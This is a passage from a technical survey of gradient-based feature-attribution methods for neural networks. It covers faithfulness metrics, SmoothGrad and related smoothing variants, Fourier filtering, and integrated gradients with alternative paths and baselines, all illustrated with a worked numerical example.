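Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight criteria and argue that all of them express one incompletely specified requirement, that an explanation must be accurate about the model's outputs. The requirement is incomplete because a list of scores has no fixed meaning. A reader may take it as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of features, or a selection of the few that matter. The criteria differ because they test different readings, and the choice between them has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

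Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their method divides the difference in predicted default risk among factors such as credit history. Each factor's share is its average effect over all orders in which the factors could be switched from the reference values to the applicant's. The lender then lists the factors with the largest shares in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should lie near the approval threshold, because applicants should learn from the notice where they fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although the published example uses a more favourable profile.

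Knowing the purpose of the notice is not enough to decide how to treat factors that act together. For example, suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4 but have no effect separately, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, and an applicant whose credit use was misreported would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would avoid this problem, but it fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing, as with deleting x1 alone in the running example.

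Tomsett and colleagues concluded that faithfulness metrics generally don't measure the same underlying quantity. They borrowed a principle from psychological testing, that a valid metric must at least give consistent results. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, to 86% accuracy, and computed maps for all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. The first of three metrics correlated pixels' scores with the drop in output when each pixel alone was replaced. The other two removed pixels cumulatively, either most relevant first (MoRF) or least relevant first (LeRF), and averaged the drop in output. A good map should produce a large drop under MoRF and a small one under LeRF.

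The rankings nearly reversed between the two orders. With the dataset's mean colour as the replacement value, gradient times input came first under MoRF and last under LeRF, where the edge detector was among the best. The correlation between the single-pixel metric and MoRF across images ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Even under a single metric, the ranking varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement, never exceeded 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one model on one task, so their results show only that metrics can be unreliable.

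The reversal partly fits the view of Shanklin and colleagues, since MoRF tests whether the network depends on the high-scoring pixels and LeRF tests whether it can do without the low-scoring ones. The edge detector is a harder case for their view. It gives low scores to flat blocks of colour, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little information. The network can therefore do without those pixels, even though the edge detector doesn't use the network. If faithfulness is only accuracy about outputs, the edge map is faithful in this respect. Anyone who objects that a faithful map must depend on the model has a different concept of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that rival concepts are possible, such as one based on the network's internal computation, but their framework allows only criteria that compare outputs, so the eight criteria can't show that there is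 just one concept.

Other results look more like measurement problems. When random colours replaced the mean colour, SHAP overtook gradient times input at the top of the MoRF ranking. SHAP approximates the kind of averaging over orders that the bank uses. If both replacements are just ways to delete a pixel, at least one of them does it badly. The disagreement between images is even harder to attribute to an unspecified requirement, because it occurs with the comparisons, assessment and aggregation all fixed. It may reflect real differences in how well a method explains each image, but then a method's average score is a poor guide to how well it will explain the next one.

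More recent comparisons also find weak agreement. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for document-reading models, reports no correlation between infidelity and the other faithfulness metrics, and correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 for sensitivity-n. Pooling results from different models and datasets may exaggerate such disagreement. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from each explanation and tests it on new data. This measure's correlation with infidelity is 0.12 across all results, but 0.43 when comparing methods on the same dataset, model and data split. The paper also estimates how well any additive explanation could fit the model, to distinguish a poor explanation from a model that no list of scores can describe, such as the running example at (2, 1, 0).

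## Averaging and filtering gradients

The simplest way to clean a gradient map without retraining the network is SmoothGrad, the averaging method of Smilkov and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of the input x, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score for each copy.
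4. Average the n gradients, pixel by pixel.

SG(x) = (1/n) · [∇f(x + ε1) + ... + ∇f(x + εn)]

Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a share of the image's range, the difference between its largest and smallest values. Judging by eye, they found that noise of 10 to 20% gave the best maps on ImageNet photographs, although the ideal level varied from image to image, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than plain gradients, especially when the object stood against a uniform background. They had no firm explanation for the background's effect. Researchers still use similar settings. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) recommends noise of 5 to 20% and about 50 copies.

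### The model that SmoothGrad describes

SmoothGrad's surrogate model can be written down exactly. Suppose we blur the model itself, replacing its output at x with its average output over noisy copies of x:

f̃(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

When x moves slightly, every copy x + ε moves by the same amount. The slope of the average is therefore the average of the slopes:

∇f̃(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, and therefore the exact gradient of the blurred model. Sarpong and Commey note that this requires a gradient that grows no faster than a polynomial. ReLU networks meet this condition, and their kinks don't matter because a noisy copy of the input has probability zero of landing exactly on one. The explanation gap is then the difference between the gradients of f and f̃.

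The noise level σ determines which variations in the model affect the map most. Blurring multiplies the height of a ripple of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2), and taking the slope multiplies it by ω. The ripple's effect on the map is therefore proportional to ω·exp(−σ²ω²/2), which peaks at ω = 1/σ and decreases at lower and higher frequencies. Consistent with this, *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* cites earlier work that describes SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter whose maps can change drastically with σ.

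The identity fails if we take absolute values before averaging, as Sarpong and Commey do in their definition of SmoothGrad. Smilkov and colleagues give a practical reason to ignore signs. A dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a bright ball on a dark background has a positive one, although both are evidence for a ball. But if we drop the signs before averaging, opposite slopes no longer cancel. If a pixel's slope is 5 in half of the copies and −5 in the other half, the signed average is 0, which is correct for the blurred model, while the average of the absolute values is 5. Taking the absolute value after averaging avoids this problem.

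### Smoothing the running example

In the running example at (2, 1, 0), the slope for x1 is 1 if the noisy sum of x1 and x2 is below 1, and 0 otherwise. The noisy sum has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of σ√2, so the smoothed slope is the probability that it falls below 1. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the smoothed slopes are:

x1 and x2: Φ(−√2/σ)

x3: 5·exp(−(500σ)²/2)

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
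|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad with absolute values, σ = 1 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 3.18 |

Even a σ of 0.005 reduces the spurious slope of x3 from 5 to 0.22. Saturation is much harder to repair, because the noise must be large enough to move some noisy copies of the input back across the kink. The input's values range from 0 to 2, so the usual noise level of 10 to 20% of the range gives a σ of 0.2 to 0.4. At that level, x1 and x2 score no more than 0.0002. At σ = 1, half the range, multiplying the smoothed slopes by the input accounts for only 0.24 of the output difference of 1. If the absolute values of the slopes are averaged instead, x3 keeps a score of 3.18 and still dominates the map.

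The table gives exact averages, which would take infinitely many copies. In a single copy, the slope of x3 is 5 times the cosine of a practically random angle, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Averaging n copies divides this standard deviation by √n. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) reports that earlier work established this rate for SmoothGrad in general. With 50 copies, the remaining error on x3 is about 0.5, more than six times the score of x1. It takes about 2,000 copies to reduce the error to 0.079, the score of x1, and about 200,000 to reduce it to a tenth of that. A 50-copy map can thus still contain speckle that comes from neither the model nor its blurred version.

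Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, for example by making a black pixel darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats such samples as a second source of noise, introduced by SmoothGrad itself, and estimates their proportion at up to 12.6%.

### When smoothing makes a map more faithful

Yeh and colleagues prove that averaging can make an attribution both more stable and more faithful. They measure instability by the largest change in the map when the input moves by a distance of at most r:

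instability(φ, x) = max of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The smoothed map φ_k(x) is a weighted average of the maps φ(z) at points z near x. Its instability at x never exceeds the average instability of the original maps at those points. For infidelity, the mean squared error in predicting the effect of a change I, they prove a similar bound with two constants:

infidelity(φ_k, x) ≤ C2 / (1 − 2√C1) · (average of infidelity(φ, z) over z near x)

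C1 compares two quantities: how much the model's actual response to I varies between neighbouring points, and how large the errors of the unsmoothed maps are. It is small when the model's responses are much steadier than its gradient. C2 is the share of the squared error that survives averaging:

C2 = (average error)² / average of (error²), where error = I·φ(z) − [f(x) − f(x − I)]

Here the numerator and denominator are also averaged over I, and each constant is the maximum over all x. C2 is at most 1 and is small when neighbouring maps err in opposite directions. If C2 is less than 1 − 2√C1, the smoothed map has lower infidelity than the neighbouring maps do on average. Yeh and colleagues state the condition as C1 ≤ 1/√2, which is too loose because 1 − 2√C1 is positive only if C1 is below 1/4.

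Feature x3 shows how the conditions work. With σ = 0.1 and a change of 0.1 in x3, the model's response varies by only a few thousandths, while the gradient's predictions range from −0.5 to 0.5, so C1 is about 0.00008 and C2 about 0.00006. The theorem then guarantees that smoothing cuts the infidelity from an average of about 0.13 to at most 0.000007. For a change of 0.0001, the gradient predicts the response almost perfectly, so the response varies as much as the gradient does and C1 is close to 1. The theorem then gives no guarantee, and smoothing increases the infidelity, because over such a small step the slope of 5 predicts the response far better than a score of 0 does.

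In experiments by Yeh and colleagues, the benefit of smoothing depended heavily on the data. On handwritten digits, smoothing reduced the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and its instability from 0.86 to 0.23. For gradient times input, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10, with no change in instability, and only from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet. Scores computed specifically to minimise infidelity had infidelities of 2.27 and 0.04 on the same two datasets, so smoothing closed little of the gap. When the researchers widened the noise on the digits, infidelity first fell and then rose, while instability kept falling, so a user can't find the right noise level by looking for the most stable map.

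The same paper tested whether sixteen people could use attributions to tell apart two classifiers, one that relied on a picture and one that relied on the caption beside it. Smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants' accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Their accuracy was 88% with scores optimised for the removal of either half of the image.

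### Squares, variances and noisy weights

Several methods keep the noisy copies but combine the gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared, also called SquareGrad, averages the squares of the gradients, so it measures how large the slopes near the input typically are, regardless of sign. VarGrad takes their variance and measures how much the slopes vary. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, write VarGrad in a form that connects all three methods:

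VarGrad = SmoothGrad-Squared − (SmoothGrad)²

They show that VarGrad doesn't depend on the gradient at the input, only on higher derivatives. This is because adding a linear function to the model adds the same constant to every gradient, which leaves the variance unchanged. In the investor example, which is linear, VarGrad therefore gives both inputs a score of zero.

Seo and colleagues also expand SmoothGrad as a series that starts with the plain gradient and adds terms in σ² and higher powers. They conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. But for a model with enough derivatives, the series is another way to write the gradient of the blurred model. For x3, it is 5·[1 − (500σ)²/2 + (500σ)⁴/8 − ...]. At σ = 0.1, the first three terms are 5, −6,250 and about 3.9 million, yet the whole series adds up to almost zero. We can therefore infer little about the result from the fact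 that its first term is the plain gradient.

| Running example, σ = 1 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.079 | 0.079 | 12.5 |
| VarGrad | 0.072 | 0.072 | 12.5 |

Both variants score x3 more than 150 times as high as x1, because they detect steep slopes that alternate in sign. Even so, they do well on photographs. Muzellec and colleagues scored methods by restoring and removing pixels in order of attribution, and both variants got 0.36, against 0.23 for SmoothGrad. This may be because a photograph's steepest and least stable slopes tend to lie on the object, so ranking pixels by instability also ranks them roughly by importance. Neither variant's definition guarantees that the two rankings will agree.

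Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, add noise to the network's weights instead of the input. NoiseGrad multiplies each weight by a random factor with a mean of 1, computes the gradient at the original input, and averages the results over many altered networks. It therefore measures the average sensitivity of a family of similar models. The user raises the noise level until the network loses about 5% of its accuracy above chance. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input, at about half the usual level for each.

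Bykov and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad does more than average out ripples. They found that noise of 10 to 20% carries many inputs across the decision boundary, where the output changes fastest, and they suggest that much of the useful signal comes from there. In the running example, the small scores of x1 and x2 at σ = 1 come entirely from the copies that cross the kink, about 4 in 50. NoiseGrad is meant to produce the same effect by moving the boundary towards the input.

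They compared the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, using 256 test images and a small residual network:

| | Localization (high is good) | Faithfulness (high is good) | Instability (low is good) | Sparseness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
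| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Localization measures how well the highest scores coincide with the digit, and faithfulness is a correlation between scores and drops in output. FusionGrad reduces instability to a fifth of the plain gradient's, but it raises faithfulness by only 0.03, which is small relative to the standard deviation across images of about 0.15. NoiseGrad can leave in place a ripple that SmoothGrad removes. If we treat the 500 in the running example as a weight, multiplying it by random factors with a mean of 1 leaves the average slope with respect to x3 at 5, because every altered ripple is still rising at x3 = 0.

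### Filtering across the picture

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's score over nearby inputs. FORGrad, a method from Muzellec and colleagues, instead smooths a single gradient map across neighbouring pixels. The two methods remove different faults. On a linear classifier, for example, SmoothGrad leaves the speckled map unchanged, while a spatial filter erases the speckle even though it is correct. Averaging across the three rippled pixels described earlier, whose slopes are 5, 0.35 and −4.95, gives about 0.13 from a single gradient, without any noisy copies.

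Muzellec and colleagues attribute much of the grain to max-pooling and striding, which both distribute gradient unevenly in the backward pass. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, often two by two. A tiny change to any other value in the window has no effect on the output, so backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the largest value and zero to the others. This produces a checkerboard of spikes and gaps. An average-pooling layer with a two-by-two window would send a quarter of the gradient to each value. In striding, a filter moves more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, every second pixel lies under two filter positions and the rest under one, so some pixels receive gradient from more units than their neighbours.

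In a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling operation. The same happened in an untrained copy, so this increase comes from the architecture rather than training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly changed the pattern. The zeros and spikes that max-pooling produces in the gradient are correct slopes, because tiny changes to the smaller values in a window don't affect the pooling output.

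FORGrad takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, discards all frequencies above a cut-off, and transforms the result back. The filtered map predicts the same effect as the full gradient for any image change that contains only the kept frequencies, and no effect for changes that contain only the discarded ones. It therefore measures the model's sensitivity to broad changes in the image.

To choose the cut-off, Muzellec and colleagues use two tests. The insertion test restores pixels to an empty image, highest scores first, and averages the class probability along the way. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order. A good map scores high on insertion and low on deletion, so the researchers take the difference and choose the cut-off that maximises its average over 1,280 ImageNet images. They repeat this for each combination of network and attribution method. With gradient times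 input, the best cut-off was 10 on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient untouched, and at 5 the map became too diffuse to read. The table gives results for ResNet50 on a separate set of 1,280 images:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion, unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
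| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The filter adds almost no computing time. Filtered SmoothGrad comes close to the 0.41 of RISE, a method that tests thousands of randomly masked images and took 13 times as long. But the researchers chose the cut-off using the same score that the table reports. They did so on separate images, so the cut-off isn't fitted to the test pictures, but it could still suit only this score. On a second measure, similar to the correlation test for sensitivity-n, filtering made almost no difference: the plain gradient went from 0.40 to 0.39 and SmoothGrad from 0.45 to 0.44. Muzellec and colleagues respond that this measure gives higher scores to maps with more high frequencies, since even random maps score better on it when they are grainier. If so, both measures depend partly on graininess, and SmoothGrad's gain of 0.14 doesn't show whether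 the filtered map is more faithful.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, take this kind of tuning further by training a network to produce maps that maximise the insertion score directly. They state that this makes sense only if one accepts the score as a measure of faithfulness. They still describe gradient methods as fast but usually low in faithfulness, particularly for convolutional networks. FORGrad helps less with vision transformers, where the grain in the maps may have other causes. *DAVE* (2026), designed for transformers, applies Gaussian averaging to the network's effective transformation of its input, because averaging raw gradients would bring back other artefacts.

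### Averaging maps whose features move

Averaging works well if noise makes each score fluctuate around a fixed value, but badly if noise moves a feature of the map from one place to another. Suppose one noisy copy gives a single peak of height 1 at pixel 3 and another gives the same peak at pixel 7. Their average has two peaks of height 0.5, a pattern that neither copy produced. Averaging many such copies blurs the peak across all the pixels where it appeared.

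In April 2026, *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* reported this problem in a neural network that forecasts the weather over France on a 2.5-kilometre grid. The researchers explained its predictions of rain around Paris in terms of the high-altitude wind. Adding moderate noise to the wind increased the forecast error by less than 1%, but moved the centre of the attribution map by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. When the network predicted five hours ahead by feeding its own forecasts back in, the shift reached about 115 kilometres. Max-pooling can cause such shifts, because noise may change which value in a window is the largest and therefore where the gradient goes. In transformers, noise can change which parts of the input the network's attention connects.

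WassersteinGrad replaces the average with a kind of consensus position. It takes the absolute values of each noisy gradient map μ_i and rescales them to add up to 1, so that each map is like a pile of sand spread over the grid. The distance W between two maps depends on the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other, where moving sand costs its amount times the squared distance. The result is the map with the smallest total squared distance to all the noisy maps:

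μ* = the map μ that minimises W(μ, μ_1)² + ... + W(μ, μ_n)²

For the peaks at pixels 3 and 7, this gives one peak at pixel 5. This is sensible if both peaks are displaced versions of a single feature, but if the model uses both pixels, the method highlights a pixel that neither map marked. In practice, the researchers compute a slightly blurred approximation, which takes about twice as long as SmoothGrad. The result has no signs, so a second version multiplies it by the plain gradient to restore them.

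The researchers tested the methods on 100 episodes of heavy rain, with 20 noisy copies of each. For forecasts one hour ahead, WassersteinGrad's maps were about 21 times as stable as SmoothGrad's, judged by how much the spatial pattern changed under noise. In a removal test of faithfulness on forecasts five hours ahead, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad scored 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.016. That difference is too small to show that WassersteinGrad's maps are more faithful. The researchers tested only one network, and they added noise independently at each grid point, although wind does not vary that way.

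## Adding up gradients along a path

At the input of the running example, x1 and x2 have slopes of zero because the model is saturated, but closer to the baseline both slopes are 1. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper, collects slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. The features move together in a straight line, and each feature's score is the distance it travels times its average slope on the way:

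IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫ (∂f/∂x_i)(x' + α(x − x')) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In the running example, the path is (2α, α, 0), so x1 + x2 equals 3α and the model saturates a third of the way along. The slopes of x1 and x2 are 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so each averages 1/3 over the path. Since x1 changes by 2 and x2 by 1, they score 2/3 and 1/3. The slope of x3 is 5 throughout, but x3 doesn't change, so it scores 0. The three scores add up to the output difference of 1.

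In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x'_i) · (1/m) · [sum of ∂f/∂x_i at x' + (k/m)(x − x') for k = 1, ..., m]

Each point requires one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5% of the integral, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. In the running example, 20 points give (0.6, 0.3, 0), whose sum is 10% below the correct total, and 300 points reduce the shortfall to 1%.

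The scores satisfy completeness for any baseline, and the proof is short. Let g(α) = f(x' + α(x − x')) be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

g'(α) = sum over i of (x_i − x'_i) · (∂f/∂x_i)(x' + α(x − x'))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x'), on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. The kinks of a ReLU network don't affect this as long as the path crosses them rather than running along them. Completeness also provides a practical check. If the computed scores don't add up to the output difference, the sum used to approximate the integral needs more points.

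The method has exposed at least one real fault in a network. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, several atoms received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. They then checked the architecture itself and found that it didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so the network did treat those atoms alike.

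### Why a straight line?

A straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. For any path γ(α) that starts at x' and ends at x, one can define

score of feature i = ∫ (∂f/∂x_i)(γ(α)) · (dγ_i/dα) dα

and the same proof shows that the scores are complete. Different paths divide the credit differently:

| Running example | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from (0, 0, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
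| x1 moves first, then x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 moves first, then x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Straight line from (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Straight line from (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with axioms, properties that they think any attribution should have. Besides completeness, these are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
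- Dummy: a feature that the function doesn't depend on scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a·f1 + b·f2 are a times the scores for f1 plus b times those for f2.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

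They first cite Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing the cost of a project among its users. They interpret it to mean that path methods are the only methods that satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. They then prove that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. On any other path from (0, ..., 0) to (1, ..., 1), some feature i is ahead of some feature j for a stretch. One can build a function that treats i and j alike and changes only on that stretch, where it equals the product of the distances the two have moved since the stretch began. The function's slope with respect to each feature is then the distance the other has moved, so j, which is behind, gets more credit than i.

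*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) argues that the first step is wrong as stated. In Friedman's setting, costs never fall as demand grows and nobody pays a negative share, whereas a network's output may fall when a pixel brightens. Without those restrictions, a path that overshoots and comes back also satisfies the four axioms. Unlike a path that moves every feature steadily towards its final value, it can give a feature a negative score even when the function never decreases. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom that no feature gets a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline to the input. The remaining methods are averages over steady paths, with some technical conditions for ReLU networks.

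If averages over paths are allowed, integrated gradients is not the only method that satisfies symmetry. Averaging over every order of moving the features one at a time, as in the fourth row of the table, satisfies it too. For the function min(x1, x2) with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while averaging over orders gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". They object to averaging on practical grounds, because a picture has far too many orders to try and switching pixels one at a time creates unnatural images. The symmetry axiom doesn't determine how to divide the credit in the running example either, because x1 and x2 have different values there.

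*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the straight-line path from other sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey think this agreement strengthens the case for integrated gradients as the standard path method, but point out that each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms therefore establish what follows from a choice of path, but not whether the network's behaviour supports it.

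### What the baseline decides

The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A near-zero output isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. With that photograph as the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect its features. A black image meets both conditions for many classifiers, but black pixels in the input then get zero attribution, as they do with gradient times input, even if the network recognises a blackbird by its colour. Lundstrom and colleagues describe several remedies, such as averaging over a black and a white baseline, or over many training images. With a random baseline X', the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f(X').

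No remedy is best for every model. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, compared maps with regions that people had marked, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance. For a classifier of ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.655 with a black baseline and 0.689 with the average of two random ones. For a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal scans, the order reversed, with 0.833 for black and 0.791 for random. These numbers measure agreement with people, so they can't identify the baseline that describes either network best. Deletion tests face the same problem when they choose a replacement value. (The FullGrad method rests on a different objection, that path scores depend on slopes far from the input.)

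### How noise enters along the path

Mehrpanah and colleagues found integrated gradients slightly grainier than plain gradients in their ReLU network, although averaging slopes along a path might be expected to remove grain. In the running example, the ripple's rising and falling slopes cancel in the exact integral, so x3's score can't exceed 0.02 in size for any baseline and input. The discrete sum is less reliable because its points can be too far apart to follow the ripple. With a baseline of 1 for x3, the exact score is about 0.005, but a 50-point sum gives −0.101, which has the wrong sign and is about twenty times too large.

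A second kind of noise remains even when the integral is exact. Suppose a model contains the term 0.01·sin(500·(p − q)), where p and q are neighbouring pixels that both go from 0 to 1. Along the straight-line path, p and q stay equal, so the term stays at zero. But its gradient is 5 with respect to p and −5 with respect to q all along the path, so the pixels' attributions are 5 and −5. These satisfy completeness because they sum to zero, which is the term's total change. If p moved first and then q, each attribution would have a magnitude of about 0.005.

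Kapishnikov and colleagues found signs of this pattern in real networks. For one photograph, the output barely changed after the first 30% of the straight path, while the gradient stayed large. Most of the gradient therefore pointed in directions that didn't affect the output along the path. Contributions from these directions would average out if the gradients at different points were unrelated, but the researchers found that the gradients were correlated.

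Integration doesn't guarantee stability either. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for models with ReLU or max operations, the change in scores relative to a small change in the input may have no fixed limit. It does have a limit if the model's gradient changes at a limited rate.

### Choosing a quieter path

Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, lets the model influence the path. Ideally, the path would minimise the total size of all contributions, ignoring their signs:

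noise(γ) = sum over i of ∫ |(∂f/∂x_i)(γ(α)) · (dγ_i/dα)| dα

Finding that path would require knowing the model's output everywhere, so the method takes a shortcut. At each moment, it moves only the features with the smallest absolute slopes:

dγ_i/dα = x_i − x'_i if |∂f/∂x_i| is the smallest among features that have not yet reached their input values, and 0 otherwise

In practice, each step moves the 10% of remaining features with the shallowest slopes. Steeper features move later, when their slopes may have fallen. To keep the path from straying too far from the straight line, the user can add anchors, points where the path must return to that line.

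In the running example, x1 and x2 have equal slopes and move together, so the result is again (2/3, 1/3, 0). But the rule is sensitive to tiny differences in slope. If we change the first term to min(1, x1 + 1.01·x2), x1 has the smaller slope and moves first, and the result is (1, 0, 0). With 0.99 in place of 1.01, x2 moves first and the result is (0.01, 0.99, 0). Integrated gradients gives x1 an attribution between 0.66 and 0.67 in both cases. The rule doesn't remove the noise from p and q either, because their slopes always have the same size.

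Kapishnikov and colleagues tested Guided IG on closed paths, which lead from an image through two random points and back. They argue that the correct score for every pixel is zero, since each path has a reverse path that cancels it. Over 10,000 such paths, Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than that of integrated gradients, depending on the network. However, smaller scores always give a lower error on this test, so a method that always returned zeros would get a perfect result.

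Guided IG raised agreement with the regions that people marked from 0.655 to 0.712 for the ImageNet classifier above. On retinal scans it lowered agreement from 0.833 to 0.619, though it reached 0.863 with 20 anchors. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of each image raised agreement to 0.773 on the photographs but lowered it to 0.637 on the scans, where the researchers suspect that sparser maps work better. In a test that reveals the highest-scoring regions to the network and tracks its confidence, Guided IG improved the photograph classifier's result only from 0.499 to 0.516, or to 0.551 with 40 anchors.

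Spectral IG, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, proposed in May 2026, fixes the order without consulting the model. It uses singular value decomposition to write the difference between the input and baseline images as a sum of simple patterns u_j·v_j^T with strengths σ_j. The strongest patterns usually contain an image's broad structure, and the weakest contain fine texture. The path brings in the strong ones first:

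γ(α) = x' + sum over j of φ_j(α) · σ_j · u_j · v_j^T

Each φ_j rises from 0 to 1, starting later for weaker patterns. If they all rise together, the path is the straight line again. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than earlier path methods. Their mathematical result is that each stage keeps as much of the image difference as its number of patterns allows. They state that this result justifies the construction of the path but not the faithfulness of the attributions.

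Path-sampled IG, from Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keeps the straight line but averages over baselines chosen at random along it. The average has a simple form, in which G(α) is the probability that the random baseline lies before α:

PS_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫ G(α) · (∂f/∂x_i)(x' + α(x − x')) dα

For a uniformly chosen baseline, G(α) = α, so slopes near the original baseline get little weight. Kamalov and colleagues prove that this weighting cuts the variance due to gradient noise to a third if the noise at each point of the path is independent of the noise at every other point. Kapishnikov and colleagues observed correlated gradients, which casts doubt on that assumption.

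The variance result also doesn't account for changes in the signal. In the running example, the scores fall to a sixth of their former values, to (1/9, 1/18, 0), because the output changes only in the early part of the path. The standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its former value, so the noise is about 3.5 times as large relative to the scores as before. Multiplying every integrated gradient by 0.58 would reduce the variance equally without making the map more informative.

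### Splitting the output change by slope

In all the methods so far, a feature earns credit only by moving. IDGI, which Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, designed to remove noise from any path method, drops this requirement. It takes the output change at each step from x^(k) to x^(k+1) and divides it in proportion to the squared slopes g_i at x^(k):

IDGI_i = sum over k of [g_i² / (g_1² + ... + g_n²)] · [f(x^(k+1)) − f(x^(k))]

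Yang and colleagues reason that each step has two parts, one along the gradient and one along a surface on which the output is constant. They call the second part the noise direction and discard it because it doesn't change the output. The first part accounts for the whole output change, so the scores are complete.

In the running example, the slopes along the straight path are (1, 1, 5) until the model saturates, and their squares add up to 27. IDGI therefore gives x1 and x2 1/27 of the credit each and x3 25/27, although x3 never changes along the path. The reasoning about directions fails here because IDGI keeps only the part of each step that lies along the gradient, and so explains a step that the path never took. If a step raises x1 by 0.02 and x2 by 0.01, the part along the gradient raises x1 and x2 by about 0.001 each and x3 by about 0.006. The discarded part contains nearly all the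 movement in x1 and x2, along with a fall in x3 that cancels the rise.

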